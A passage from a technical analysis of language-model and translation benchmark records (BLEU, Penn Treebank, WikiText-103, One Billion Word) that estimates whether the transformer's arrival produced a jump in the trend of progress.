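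The transformer's lead in German is large enough to remain despite most of these problems. However, Ott and colleagues note that its German training data came from the 2016 edition of the workshop rather than the 2014 edition. Chen and colleagues used the same training data for each system they trained, and the big transformer was still 2.9 BLEU ahead of ConvS2S in German, about the same lead as in the original results. This suggests that the difference in data was not the main reason for the lead.

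### The size of the jump

The transformer's German score was about one year ahead of the earlier trend. Wu and colleagues list a 2014 system that scored 20.7 BLEU in German and one that scored 37.0 in French. Both used the older phrase-based method, which assembles translations from stored phrases. From 2014 to May 2017, the best published German score, including ensembles, rose by about 1.9 BLEU a year. Extending that trend to June 2017 gives roughly 26.6, compared with the transformer's 28.4.

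Shorter baselines give widely different estimates of how far the transformer was ahead of the trend. The German ensemble record rose by only 0.13 BLEU between September 2016 and May 2017, a rate that would put the transformer ten years ahead. The single-model record rose by 1.4 BLEU in the four months from GNMT to the mixture-of-experts model, which would put the transformer less than two months ahead. Each of these rates is based on just two systems. The three-year baseline seems the most sensible, although its trend may be unusually steep because it includes the switch from phrase-based to neural translation.

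For French, the same method also puts the transformer about one year ahead of the trend if only single systems are compared. Their best score had been rising by about 1.2 BLEU a year, which predicts roughly 40.7 for June 2017, compared with the transformer's 41.8. With ensembles included, the earlier trend predicts almost exactly 41.8, so there is no jump. The lower score of 41.0 would put the transformer below the trend that includes ensembles.

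Scores showed no sign of rising faster the following year either. In June 2018, Ott and colleagues set new records with the same big transformer design. They used lower-precision arithmetic and raised the amount of text used for each update from about 25,000 tokens to about 400,000, which let them spread the work over 128 GPUs. Their German score was 0.9 points above the original transformer's, about half the earlier yearly gain. Their French score was 1.4 points higher, close to the earlier rate, or 2.2 points higher if the original score was 41.0.

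The French improvement is larger than the transformer's original lead over the best single model, and it required no new architecture. Some of it probably came from more training, since the French run used about 1,090 GPU-hours on newer chips, compared with about 670 for the original. Ott and colleagues also tried adding well over 100 million sentence pairs collected from the web, which raised the German score by another 0.5 but lowered the French score by 1.1.

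## Penn Treebank perplexity

Recurrent networks held the Penn Treebank record before the transformer appeared, and they still held it at the end of 2019 among models trained only on that corpus. The best transformer trained this way roughly matched an LSTM from 14 months earlier.

The table below lists test perplexities for the main record-setting models, plus Transformer-XL. A "plain" score comes from a model trained only on Penn Treebank, with its weights fixed during the test. The next column adds dynamic evaluation or a neural cache, which stores the network's recent hidden states and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. The last column is for models also trained on other text. All scores are for single models.

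| Date | Model | Parameters | Plain | Dynamic evaluation or cache | Other training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 66M | 78.4 | – | – |
| Dec 2015 | Variational LSTM | 66M | 75.2 | – | – |
| Jul 2016 | Recurrent highway network | 23M | 65.4 | – | – |
| Nov 2016 | Cell found by automated search | 54M | 62.4 | – | – |
| Aug 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24M | 57.3 | 52.8 (cache) | – |
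| Sep 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 24M | – | 51.1 | – |
| Nov 2017 | AWD-LSTM, mixture of softmaxes | 22M | 54.4 | 47.7 | – |
| Aug 2018 | AWD-LSTM-DOC | 23M | 52.4 | – | – |
| Sep 2018 | FRAGE | 22M | – | 46.5 | – |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL | 24M | 54.5 | – | – |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,542M | – | – | 35.8 |
| Apr 2019 | BERT-Large-CAS | 395M | – | – | 31.3 (word pieces) |
| Jun 2019 | LSTM with adversarial training | 22M | 52.2 | 46.0 | – |
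| Sep 2019 | Mogrifier LSTM | 24M | 51.0 | 45.0 | – |

Some dates on public leaderboards are unreliable. OpenCodePapers dates one LSTM's score of 46.3 to August 2017, but that model uses a mixture of softmaxes, a technique first published that November. The leaderboard uses the date of a paper's first version even when the score comes from a later version. The 2016 date for the recurrent highway network may be too early for the same reason.

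### Preventing memorization

The 2014 LSTM had about 70 parameters for every word of training text. Without regularization to limit memorization, researchers had to keep their networks small. The best unregularized LSTM that Zaremba and colleagues trained had 200 units per layer and a perplexity of 114.5.

"Recurrent Neural Network Regularization" (2014) reduced overfitting in LSTMs with dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The paper applied dropout between layers but not between one word and the next, where repeated noise would have disrupted the LSTM's memory. This made it possible to use 1,500 units per layer, and the resulting model reached a perplexity of 78.4, better than the 80.0 from averaging ten unregularized LSTMs.

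*A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) extended dropout to the recurrent connections by zeroing the same units at every word in a sequence. This method lowered the record perplexity to 75.2.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, took a different approach to those connections. Their AWD-LSTM is an ordinary three-layer LSTM with an unusually careful training method. Its first main technique is weight dropping. At each step, an LSTM multiplies its previous hidden state by a set of recurrent weights. Merity and colleagues set a random half of those weights to zero before each stretch of about 70 words and kept them at zero throughout it. This prevents the network from depending on particular weights without adding fresh noise to its memory at each word. Because the LSTM's equations stay the same,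 standard fast GPU code still works.

The second technique is averaging. Ordinary training adjusts the weights after each small batch of text, and with a constant learning rate they end up bouncing around a good solution without settling on it. Averaging uses the mean of the weights $w_i$ from some step $T$ to the last step $K$:

$$\bar w=\frac{1}{K-T+1}\sum_{i=T}^{K}w_i$$

The average includes poor weights if $T$ is too early, and training takes many extra steps if $T$ is too late. Merity and colleagues set $T$ automatically, starting the average once perplexity on validation text had failed to improve for several checks.

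Removing weight dropping raised AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 57.3 to 68.9, and removing averaging raised it to 63.7. Tests like these tend to overstate each technique's value, because the researchers had tuned the other settings with it in place, but the results still show how much the score depends on training choices. AWD-LSTM beat a previous record holder that had more than twice as many parameters and a complicated recurrent cell designed by a search algorithm. A month earlier, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) had also beaten that model, reaching 58.3 with a carefully tuned LSTM.

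In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) trained an AWD-LSTM with settings chosen for a different model, and its perplexity was 74.9 instead of 59.0. In log-perplexity, that difference is nearly as large as the plain record's entire improvement from December 2015 to August 2017.

### Mixture of softmaxes

The next record came from a change to the output layer. A standard language model represents the context $c$ as a vector $h_c$ of length $d$ and each vocabulary word $x$ as a vector $w_x$ of the same length. It scores each word by the dot product of the two vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

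Yang and colleagues pointed out that this design limits the probabilities a model can produce. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every word. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, and the dot product limits that rank to about $d$. On Penn Treebank, which has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, AWD-LSTM used a $d$ of 400. If the correct table for English has a much higher rank, the model can't produce exactly the right probabilities for every context, even if it summarizes each one perfectly.

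Increasing $d$ would add many parameters and encourage memorization. Yang and colleagues instead computed several softmaxes and averaged their probabilities, with weights $\pi_{c,k}$ that depend on the context and sum to one:

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{c,k}\,\frac{\exp(h_{c,k}^{\top}w_x)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(h_{c,k}^{\top}w_{x'})}$$

The logarithm of this sum isn't a simple dot product, so the limit no longer applies. With 15 softmaxes, the measured rank rose to 9,981 and perplexity fell to 54.4, with slightly fewer parameters than AWD-LSTM. A control model of the same size averaged the context vectors before a single softmax, which keeps the rank low. It scored 57.6, compared with 56.0 for the mixture at the same stage of training, so the gain didn't come only from the extra layer. Training the mixture usually took two to three times as long.

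This improvement has little to do with recurrence, since a transformer with a standard output layer has the same limit. *Direct Output Connection for a High-Rank Language Model* (2018) extended the idea by adding softmaxes computed from the LSTM's middle layers and reached a perplexity of 52.4.

### Transformer-XL and the Mogrifier LSTM

Zhilin Yang and Zihang Dai led the work on both the mixture of softmaxes and Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information between segments of text. Transformer-XL scored 54.52 on Penn Treebank in January 2019, and their earlier mixture-of-softmaxes LSTM had scored 54.44. The two are effectively tied, because the 0.08 difference is smaller than the 0.1 or 0.2 between repeated training runs of the 2015 variational LSTM.

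Dai and colleagues claimed a record only among models without "two-step finetuning", a second round of weight averaging on the same corpus that starts from the finished model. Transformer-XL beat the mixture of softmaxes, which scored 55.97 without this finetuning. But it did not set a record even in this narrower category, because AWD-LSTM-DOC had already reached 52.87 without finetuning in August 2018. Dai and colleagues left that model out of their comparison.

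Transformer-XL's score also depended partly on earlier LSTM research, because Dai and colleagues followed AWD-LSTM in using the 2015 dropout method and weight averaging. The transformer might have done better with methods developed for it. Several groups had spent years learning how to regularize LSTMs on this corpus, and nobody had done the same for transformers. A 2021 version of Transformer-XL with automatically designed dropout patterns is a little evidence against this explanation, since OpenCodePapers lists its score as 54.9.

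Meanwhile, LSTMs kept improving. *Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) changed the inputs to the LSTM at each step. Normally a word has the same input vector wherever it appears, so "bank" has the same vector in a story about a river as in one about a loan. In the Mogrifier, the previous hidden state first rescales each entry of the word's vector by a factor between 0 and 2. The rescaled word vector then rescales the hidden state in the same way. After five or six such rounds, both go into an ordinary LSTM.

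The Mogrifier scored 51.0, or 50.1 when Melis and colleagues averaged 200 predictions made with different random dropout. Their standard LSTM of the same size, tuned the same way, scored 54.6, another tie with Transformer-XL. But they didn't train a Transformer-XL themselves, and they cautioned that differences in set-up ruled out a fair comparison.

The Mogrifier reached a perplexity of 45.0 with dynamic evaluation, or 44.8 with the averaged predictions. The previous record holders with dynamic evaluation were also LSTMs. *FRAGE* (2018) improved the word vectors, especially for rare words, and *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training* (2019) added carefully chosen noise to the output layer during training.

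### Models that had trained on other text

Perplexity in the table fell sharply only once, in early 2019, with two pretrained transformers, GPT-2 and BERT-Large-CAS. In *Language Models with Transformers*, Wang, Li and Smola (2019) built BERT-Large-CAS from BERT, a Google model pretrained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. BERT normally uses the words on both sides of a gap, so they masked the later words to make it predict text in order.

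This was not enough to make it a good language model. The smaller version of BERT scored 62.4 when they simply added a new output layer and trained that, and 67.4 when they updated all its weights on Penn Treebank. Wang, Li and Smola attributed the worse score to overfitting. They then used a search procedure, "coordinate architecture search", to find a better way to adapt the model:

1. Start with the pretrained network.
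2. Make random changes, which can include freezing some of the transformer layers or adding up to three LSTM layers before or after them.
3. Train this version on Penn Treebank, and keep it if its validation perplexity is the best so far.
4. Repeat for ten steps.

The search lowered perplexity to 34.5 for the smaller BERT and 31.3 for the larger one. The best design put LSTM layers after the transformer layers. Without any LSTM layers, the smaller model scored 36.6. When the researchers instead added a second stack of transformer layers, the smaller model scored 425, probably because the stack added far too many new parameters for so little text.

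Most of the apparent improvement over earlier LSTMs comes from a change of units. BERT splits text into word pieces, and Wang, Li and Smola acknowledged that their scores were not comparable with word-level ones. They also trained an LSTM with a mixture of softmaxes on BERT's word pieces, without pretraining, and it scored 38.0, compared with 54.4 for the word-level version. On a log scale, the change of units therefore accounts for about 65% of the difference between 54.4 and 31.3.

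If the LSTM predicted the text equally well as words and as word pieces, there were about 10% more word pieces than words, and BERT-Large-CAS's score converts to a word-level perplexity of roughly 44. That would be much better than a plain LSTM, but only about as good as the Mogrifier with dynamic evaluation. The remaining gain over the LSTM also can't be credited to the transformer alone, since BERT-Large-CAS had far more parameters and had trained on other text.

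The leaderboard *Language Modelling on Penn Treebank (Word Level)* ranks BERT-Large-CAS first with a validation perplexity of 36.1, ahead of the 44.8 it lists for the Mogrifier. The entry is labeled as using extra data, but nothing shows that the model predicted word pieces.

### The trend before and after June 2017

The plain record fell from 78.4 in September 2014 to 62.4 in November 2016, or about 0.106 a year in log-perplexity. At that rate, it would have reached 57.7 in August 2017, when AWD-LSTM scored 57.3, and 51.5 in August 2018, when AWD-LSTM-DOC scored 52.4. It would have reached about 49.6 in January 2019, which puts Transformer-XL nearly a year behind the trend.

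From AWD-LSTM to the Mogrifier, log-perplexity fell by only about 0.056 a year, roughly half the earlier rate. Perplexity may have been approaching the floor set by the unpredictability of the text, or researchers may have been losing interest in such a small corpus. Progress neither jumped nor sped up after the transformer appeared.

Mixing the table's plain and dynamic-evaluation scores would create a false break in the trend around the time the transformer arrived. The plain record was 62.4 in November 2016, and the best score with dynamic evaluation was 47.7 a year later. Treating them as one series gives a fall of 0.27 in log-perplexity in one year, about 2.5 times the earlier rate, while the plain scores alone fell by 0.14. An analyst who set the break date at June 2017 might credit the transformer for the faster fall, although every model involved was recurrent.

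The smooth progress of 2017 and 2018 therefore mostly reflects LSTM researchers' improvements to regularization, tuning and output layers. It is weak evidence about the transformer, because few people were trying to set records with transformers on this corpus. The transformer's main practical advantage, faster training, also matters little on this benchmark because the corpus is too small to support a larger model. Most of the later record-setting models had 22 to 24 million parameters, and even the large LSTM of 2014 took only a day to train on one GPU.

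Melis and colleagues saw this as a reason to use small datasets, arguing that scores more clearly reflect how well a model generalizes when size isn't the limiting factor. On that view, the tie between Transformer-XL and a well-tuned LSTM is informative because self-attention showed no advantage at equal size and with a million words of training text. Regularization has such large effects that it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion.

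Recurrent models kept setting the records for this corpus well after 2019. A variant of the Mogrifier reached 44.6 with dynamic evaluation in *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (2021). Melis improved the record again in *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022), scoring 47.9 without dynamic evaluation and 42.9 with it, according to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*.

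## WikiText-103 perplexity

The fall in perplexity is clearest on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 100 million words from Wikipedia articles. The best score fell from 37.2 before the transformer to 18.3 in January 2019. The largest drop came in September 2018, when a transformer first took the record.

The table below lists test perplexities for the main entries. As before, a "plain" score comes from a model with fixed weights and no cache. The table includes only models trained solely on WikiText-103, so it omits GPT-2.

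| Date | Model | Parameters | Plain | Cache or adaptation during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | LSTM | – | 48.7 | 40.8 |
| Dec 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 229M | 37.2 | – |
| Mar 2018 | QRNN | 151M | 33.0 | – |
| Mar 2018 | LSTM with Hebbian softmax | – | 34.3 | 29.2 |
| Sep 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 247M | 20.5 | – |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL (standard) | 151M | 24.0 | – |
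| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL (large) | 257M | 18.3 | – |

Two of these entries have uncertain dates. The convolutional network's paper first appeared in December 2016, but the score of 37.2 is in the 2017 conference version and may be several months newer. Later work often gives the September 2018 transformer a score of 18.7, which comes from a revised version of its paper.

### The records before September 2018

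Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016) reported the LSTM score of 48.7 as a baseline in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, to show how much a neural cache could help. Their cache of 2,000 words lowered perplexity to 40.8. The LSTM had 1,024 units, and they kept most of the settings from their experiments on much smaller corpora.

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) did much better without recurrence. Its network is convolutional, like ConvS2S, and uses gates like those in an LSTM to control how much of each layer's result passes to the next. It reached a perplexity of 37.2, even though the sizes of its 14 layers imply that each prediction depended on only the previous 47 words. A recurrent network therefore did not hold the plain record on this corpus when the first transformer language models appeared, unless one counts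 the only partly recurrent QRNN of March 2018.

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, used a quasi-recurrent network (QRNN) to save time. A QRNN does its large matrix multiplications for all positions at once, so only an entry-by-entry update that takes little compute has to run in sequence. On WikiText-103, the QRNN trained 3.1 times as fast per batch as an LSTM and reached a perplexity of 33.0 after 12 hours on one GPU.

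In the same month, Rae, Dyer and colleagues (2018) reached a perplexity of 29.2 with an LSTM in *Fast Parametric Learning with Activation Memorization*. They tried 96 configurations, and the best plain LSTM scored 36.4. They then changed how the output layer learns rare words. Normally a word's output vector moves a little at each training step, so a word that occurs only a few times never gets a good vector. Their "Hebbian softmax" mixes the network's current hidden state into the word's vector until the word has occurred a set number of times. This lowered perplexity to 34.3, with nearly all the gain on less frequent words. Adding a cache of 10,000 words lowered it to 29.9, and small weight adjustments during the test brought it to 29.2.

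The plain LSTM's perplexity fell from 48.7 to 36.4, a drop of 0.29 in log-perplexity. Much of the early progress on this benchmark therefore came from larger, better-tuned LSTMs reaching perplexities that the architecture already allowed.

### Adaptive inputs and rare words

If each of the 267,735 distinct words in WikiText-103 had a vector with 1,024 entries, the table of word vectors would hold about 274 million parameters, most of them for words that hardly ever occur. Baevski and Auli (2018), in *Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling*, gave rare words shorter vectors. They sorted the vocabulary by frequency into three bands:

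- the 20,000 most common words have vectors of length 1,024
- the next 40,000 have vectors of length 256
- the remaining 200,000 or so have vectors of length 64

A learned linear map for each band converts its vectors to length 1,024, so the transformer's layers receive inputs of the same size for every word. Ignoring these maps, the table needs about

$$20{,}000\times1{,}024+40{,}000\times256+200{,}000\times64\approx43.5\text{ million}$$

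parameters, roughly a sixth of the full-length version. Shorter vectors also make it harder for the model to memorize the few sentences in which a rare word occurs.

The output layer uses the same bands through adaptive softmax, an earlier method that saves computation. The model computes probabilities for the common words and for two markers that stand for the rarer bands, and it computes probabilities within a rare band only when necessary. Baevski and Auli also made the input and output layers share their word vectors.

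"Adaptive Input Representations for Neural Language Modeling" compared adaptive word vectors with ordinary ones in the same 16-layer transformer. With ordinary vectors of length 512 and separate input and output tables, the model had 477 million parameters and a test perplexity of 24.9. Sharing the tables reduced the parameters to 340 million and the perplexity to 23.4. The adaptive version had 247 million parameters and a perplexity of 20.5. It trained in 30 hours, while the other two took 56 or 57.

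A good part of the new record came from the treatment of the vocabulary. Baevski and Auli also tested their transformer with vocabulary layers like the QRNN's, in which all word vectors have the same length. This version scored 25.5 on validation text, compared with 32.0 for the QRNN and 19.8 for the transformer with adaptive inputs. On a log scale, slightly more than half of the improvement over the QRNN came from changing the vocabulary layers. The share is 28% if measured from the transformer with shared ordinary vectors, which scored 22.6.

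Adding dropout, a form of regularization, to the rarer-word bands of an adaptive output layer also improved validation perplexity, from 24.7 to 21.2. None of these techniques depends on self-attention, so an LSTM could have used them too. Ho and colleagues later used Shapley values, which divide a joint gain among its causes, to separate such contributions.

The revised version of the paper, for ICLR 2019, reports a perplexity of 18.7. Longer context explains most or all of the difference. Training on blocks of 3,072 words instead of 512 lowered perplexity by nearly 1.2 points, and giving the model more preceding text during testing lowered it by another 0.6.

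### How Transformer-XL uses earlier text

Ordinary transformer language models passed no information from one segment of text to the next, so the first words of each segment were hard to predict. One remedy during testing was to move the segment forward one word at a time, but the model then had to recompute the whole segment for each prediction.

Transformer-XL keeps the vectors that each layer computed for the previous segment. If $h_\tau^{n-1}$ contains the vectors from layer $n-1$ for segment $\tau$, then layer $n$ works on the next segment with the extended context

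$$\tilde h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}=\left[\,\text{SG}(h_\tau^{\,n-1})\circ h_{\tau+1}^{\,n-1}\right]$$

where $\circ$ joins the two sets of vectors end to end. The queries come only from the new segment, but the keys and values come from both. SG stands for "stop gradient", which means that the training signal does not flow back into the old segment. This keeps the cost of training manageable.

Each layer reaches one segment further back than the layer below it. With ten layers and segments of 100 words, information could in principle travel about 1,000 words. The transformer that held the record in January 2019 therefore used a form of recurrence, which the 2017 design had removed. Unlike an LSTM, it keeps a vector for every earlier position instead of one running summary, and it still processes all the words within a segment in parallel.

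Reusing old vectors creates a problem with word order. The original transformer adds a code for each word's position in its segment, so the fifth word of the old segment and the fifth word of the new one would have the same code. Dai and colleagues replaced these codes with the distance between two words. In the first layer, the attention score between a word at position $i$ and an earlier word at position $j$ is

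$$A_{ij}=E_i^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_{k,E}E_j+E_i^{\top}W_q^{\top}W_{k,R}R_{i-j}+u^{\top}W_{k,E}E_j+v^{\top}W_{k,R}R_{i-j}$$

where $E_i$ and $E_j$ are the word vectors, $R_{i-j}$ is a fixed code for the distance, and the model learns the matrices $W$ and the vectors $u$ and $v$. The first term measures how well the two words match. The second lets the word at position $i$ favor certain distances. The third makes some words attract more attention wherever they occur, and the fourth makes some distances attract more attention whatever the words are. Because the distance codes follow a fixed formula, the model can handle longer distances in testing than it saw in training.

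Dai and colleagues tested both ideas on WikiText-103 with a smaller model of 128 million parameters, trained on segments of 128 words. The last column gives the shortest attention length at which each version reached its best score.

| Reuses earlier vectors | Position code | Perplexity | Attention length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Transformer-XL's relative code | 26.8 | 500 |
| Yes | Earlier relative code | 27.9 | 256 |
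| No | Transformer-XL's relative code | 29.0 | 260 |
| No | Earlier relative code | 29.8 | 120 |
| No | Original transformer's code | 31.0 | 120 |

Without reuse, perplexity rose by 2.3 points, and with the earlier relative positional encoding it rose by 1.2. The version with the original positional encoding also needed a different training objective, which counted only the predictions in the second half of each segment. The improvement from the bottom row to the top is 0.15 in log-perplexity, less than half the 0.35 improvement from the LSTM's 29.2 to the first transformer record of 20.5.

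### Years of prior progress

The size of the jump depends mainly on which 2016 model starts the trend. From the LSTM at 48.7 in December 2016 to the 29.2 of March 2018, log-perplexity fell from 3.886 to 3.374 in 15 months:

$$r=\frac{3.886-3.374}{1.25}\approx0.409\text{ per year}$$

Six more months at that rate gives 3.170 for September 2018, or a perplexity of 23.8. The transformer's 20.5 has a log-perplexity of 3.021, so

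$$\frac{3.170-3.021}{0.409}\approx0.4\text{ years}$$

The convolutional network's 37.2 has a log-perplexity of 3.616. Starting there gives a much slower trend, which predicts 3.277 for September 2018, or a perplexity of 26.5:

$$r=\frac{3.616-3.374}{1.25}\approx0.194\text{ per year},\qquad\frac{3.277-3.021}{0.194}\approx1.3\text{ years}$$

If the revised score of 18.7 replaces 20.5 at the same date, the two answers become 0.6 and 1.8 years. For Transformer-XL, which scored 18.3 in January 2019, they are 0.3 and 1.6 years.

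The trend could reasonably start with either the convolutional network or the LSTM. A series of record scores should begin with the best score at the time, which favors the convolutional network. But if its perplexity of 37.2 really dates from June 2017, the earlier trend was steeper than the calculation assumes, and the transformer's lead shrinks from 1.3 years to 0.6. The LSTM has a firm date, but its score was so far from the best available that starting there exaggerates the earlier rate of progress.

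Both calculations also compare an LSTM that adapted during the test with a transformer that did not. Using plain scores throughout means ending the earlier trend with the QRNN's 33.0, and the lead becomes larger:

| Start, Dec 2016 | End, Mar 2018 | Yearly fall in log-perplexity | Predicted perplexity, Sep 2018 | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 48.7 | LSTM with cache and adaptation, 29.2 | 0.41 | 23.8 | 0.4 years |
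| Convolutional, 37.2 | LSTM with cache and adaptation, 29.2 | 0.19 | 26.5 | 1.3 years |
| LSTM, 48.7 | QRNN, 33.0 | 0.31 | 28.2 | 1.0 years |
| Convolutional, 37.2 | QRNN, 33.0 | 0.10 | 31.5 | 4.5 years |

The last row is the most consistent because it uses only plain records, but its yearly rate comes from a gap of just four points between two models.

The benchmark was only two years old in September 2018, and the earlier record scores fall into two clusters, one in December 2016 and one in March 2018. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so no calculation from that line can show how far a typical result strays from the trend. The two December 2016 models give some idea, since they differ by 0.27 in log-perplexity, about three-quarters of the transformer's step from 29.2 to 20.5.

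The transformer was ahead of the trend in every version of the calculation, so a jump is likely, though its size is very uncertain. A lasting change of slope is less likely. NLP-progress lists 17.1 for the Compressive Transformer, from later in 2019, and 16.4 for Transformer-XL with dynamic evaluation, which are only 0.07 and 0.11 lower than 18.3 in log-perplexity.

### Model size, context and computing power

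The 2018 models also differed in much more than whether they used recurrence or attention.

| | LSTM with Hebbian softmax | QRNN | Transformer with adaptive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best test perplexity | 29.2 | 33.0 | 20.5 |
| Parameters | not reported | 151M | 247M |
| Layers | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Words per training segment | 100 | 140 | 512 |
| Passes through the training text | about 90 | 14 | about 180 |
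| Processors | 8 P100 | 1 Volta | 8 V100 |
| Processor-hours | about 690 | 12 | 240 |

The transformer's number of passes is calculated from its 286,000 updates of about 65,000 words each. The LSTM's processor-hours are estimated from another run, in which Rae and colleagues trained the same design on 15 billion words of books in six days. Their WikiText-103 run covered 9 billion words.

The transformer used 20 times as much processor time as the QRNN, on chips of the same generation. This makes the comparison rather unfair to the QRNN, since Merity and colleagues wanted a model that trains quickly on one processor and tuned it only coarsely.

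The LSTM probably used more processor-hours than the transformer, though on older and slower chips, so a shortage of training time doesn't obviously explain its higher perplexity. But it computed a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step, which may have taken up much of its computation. Its single layer had about 34 million parameters, and its word table had another 548 million if its word vectors were as long as its hidden state. The transformer had roughly 200 million parameters in its layers and only about 44 million in its word table.

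The standard Transformer-XL had 151 million parameters, the same as the QRNN, but reached a perplexity of 24.0 compared with the QRNN's 33.0, a reduction of 0.32 in log-perplexity. The large version lowered perplexity to 18.3, a further reduction of 0.27 in log-perplexity. So a little over half of the improvement from the QRNN to the large Transformer-XL came without any increase in parameters.

Some of that same-size advantage came from longer context. The large Transformer-XL could attend to 384 earlier positions in training and 1,600 in testing. Dai and colleagues estimated that the standard version used about 900 words of context, compared with 500 for a QRNN and 400 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. They put the ordinary transformer at 128 words, but that was the length of the segments they gave it. Baevski and Auli's model had four times as much context.

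With short segments, the ordinary transformer was hardly better than the QRNN. The version in the bottom row of the ablation table, with 128 million parameters, scored 31.0, while the QRNN scored 32.0 on validation text, a gap of only 0.03 in log-perplexity. The ablation scores are probably also from validation text, because the standard Transformer-XL scores 23.1 there and 24.0 in the main results. Dai and colleagues did not tune this reduced model to set records, and it was somewhat smaller than the QRNN, so the comparison may understate what an ordinary transformer could do.

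Still, it suggests that replacing recurrence with attention would not have produced the 2018 drop in perplexity without the accompanying longer context, deeper networks and better vocabulary layers. Some of these changes can also help other architectures. Researchers who later updated a 2003 neural language model with modern depth and training methods greatly improved its perplexity on this corpus.

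## One Billion Word perplexity

Transformers faced stronger competition on One Billion Word than on WikiText-103, because Google had already trained very large LSTMs on One Billion Word, in one case for three weeks on 32 GPUs. A transformer still set a new single-model record in September 2018, but its perplexity was well above the level expected from the 2013 to 2016 trend.

The table lists the main single models trained only on the benchmark's text. It leaves out GPT-2, which was not trained on this corpus and did poorly on it.

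| Date | Model | Parameters | Hardware and training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 | Recurrent network with 9-gram features | 20B | 24 CPUs, 10 days | 51.3 |
| Feb 2016 | LSTM with character inputs | 1.04B | 32 K40 GPUs, 3 weeks | 30.0 |
| Jan 2017 | Mixture-of-experts LSTM | 6.0B | 32 K40 GPUs, 47 hours | 28.0 |
| Sep 2018 | Transformer with adaptive inputs | 0.47B | 128 V100 GPUs, 75 hours | 24.1 |
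| Nov 2018 | Mesh-TensorFlow transformer | 4.9B | 512 TPUv2 cores, 13 hours | 24.0 (validation) |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL (base) | 0.46B | – | 23.5 |
| Jan 2019 | Transformer-XL (large) | 0.8B | – | 21.8 |

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018), which describes software for splitting one model across many processors, reports perplexity on validation text. The perplexity fell from 24.0 to 23.5 when the researchers multiplied the model's raw word scores by 0.9, which makes its predictions a little less confident. Baevski and Auli reported 24.1 in the first version of their paper and 23.0 in the revised version. Dai and colleagues list a larger Baevski and Auli model at 23.7.

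### Larger LSTMs

Chelba and colleagues set the 2013 record in the paper that introduced the benchmark. They combined a recurrent network of 1,024 units with a model based on sequences of up to nine words, and trained both on CPUs. No single model beat their result for more than two years.

*Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) then cut the perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, mainly by training much larger LSTMs. An LSTM with 512 units scored 54.1, one with 2,048 units scored 43.7, and a two-layer model with 8,192 units per layer scored 30.6. Building the input vectors from each word's spelling lowered the perplexity to 30.0 and removed about 750 million parameters.

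During training, Jozefowicz and colleagues compared the correct word at each position with 8,192 randomly drawn words. Scoring the whole vocabulary would have taken about a hundred times as much computation and made training very slow. They used the full vocabulary for testing.

They also argued that larger corpora show progress better than Penn Treebank, where overfitting is the main difficulty. Overfitting still occurred on One Billion Word, where dropout lowered the perplexity of one large LSTM from 37.9 to 32.2. On a log scale, that was a bigger gain than the first transformer record brought.

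A smaller LSTM beat the 2013 record after only two hours of training on the GPUs. The old record was therefore a poor guide to what recurrent networks could do, and a trend that starts from that record partly reflects the switch to better hardware.

### How a mixture of experts adds parameters

An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every word, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic. The mixture-of-experts LSTM avoids this by placing a layer of experts between its two LSTM layers and using only a few of the experts for each word.

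A gating network chooses the experts. If $x$ is the vector for the current position and $E_i(x)$ is the result from expert $i$, the layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(x)_i\,E_i(x),\qquad G(x)=\text{softmax}\big(\text{KeepTopK}(H(x),k)\big)$$

where $H(x)$ holds the gating network's score for each expert, plus some random noise. KeepTopK replaces all but the $k$ highest scores with minus infinity. The softmax then gives those experts a weight of exactly zero, so the computer can skip them.

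*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* tested this with four active experts per word and ten passes through the training text:

| Experts | Parameters outside the word tables | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4M | 8.4M | 45.0 |
| 32 | 37.8M | 8.4M | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273M | 8.6M | 35.7 |
| 4,096 | 4,303M | 8.9M | 34.1 |

The largest model had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest but did only 6% more arithmetic per word. Experts chosen early in training learn faster, so the gating network selects them even more often. The researchers countered this with a penalty for uneven use. Without it, the busiest of 256 experts had almost 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8 instead of about 35.6.

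The record-setting mixture-of-experts model used larger LSTM layers and larger experts. It did 143 million operations per word, slightly fewer than the 151 million of the big two-layer LSTM from 2016. After ten passes each through the training data, the mixture reached a perplexity of 28.0 and the ordinary LSTM 34.7. The difference in log-perplexity is 0.21, compared with 0.15 between the mixture and the first transformer record. The expert layer doesn't depend on recurrence, so a transformer could use one too.

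### Which years define the trend

From December 2013 to February 2016, the single-model record fell from 3.938 to 3.401 in log-perplexity, over 26 months:

$$r=\frac{3.938-3.401}{2.17}\approx0.248\text{ per year}$$

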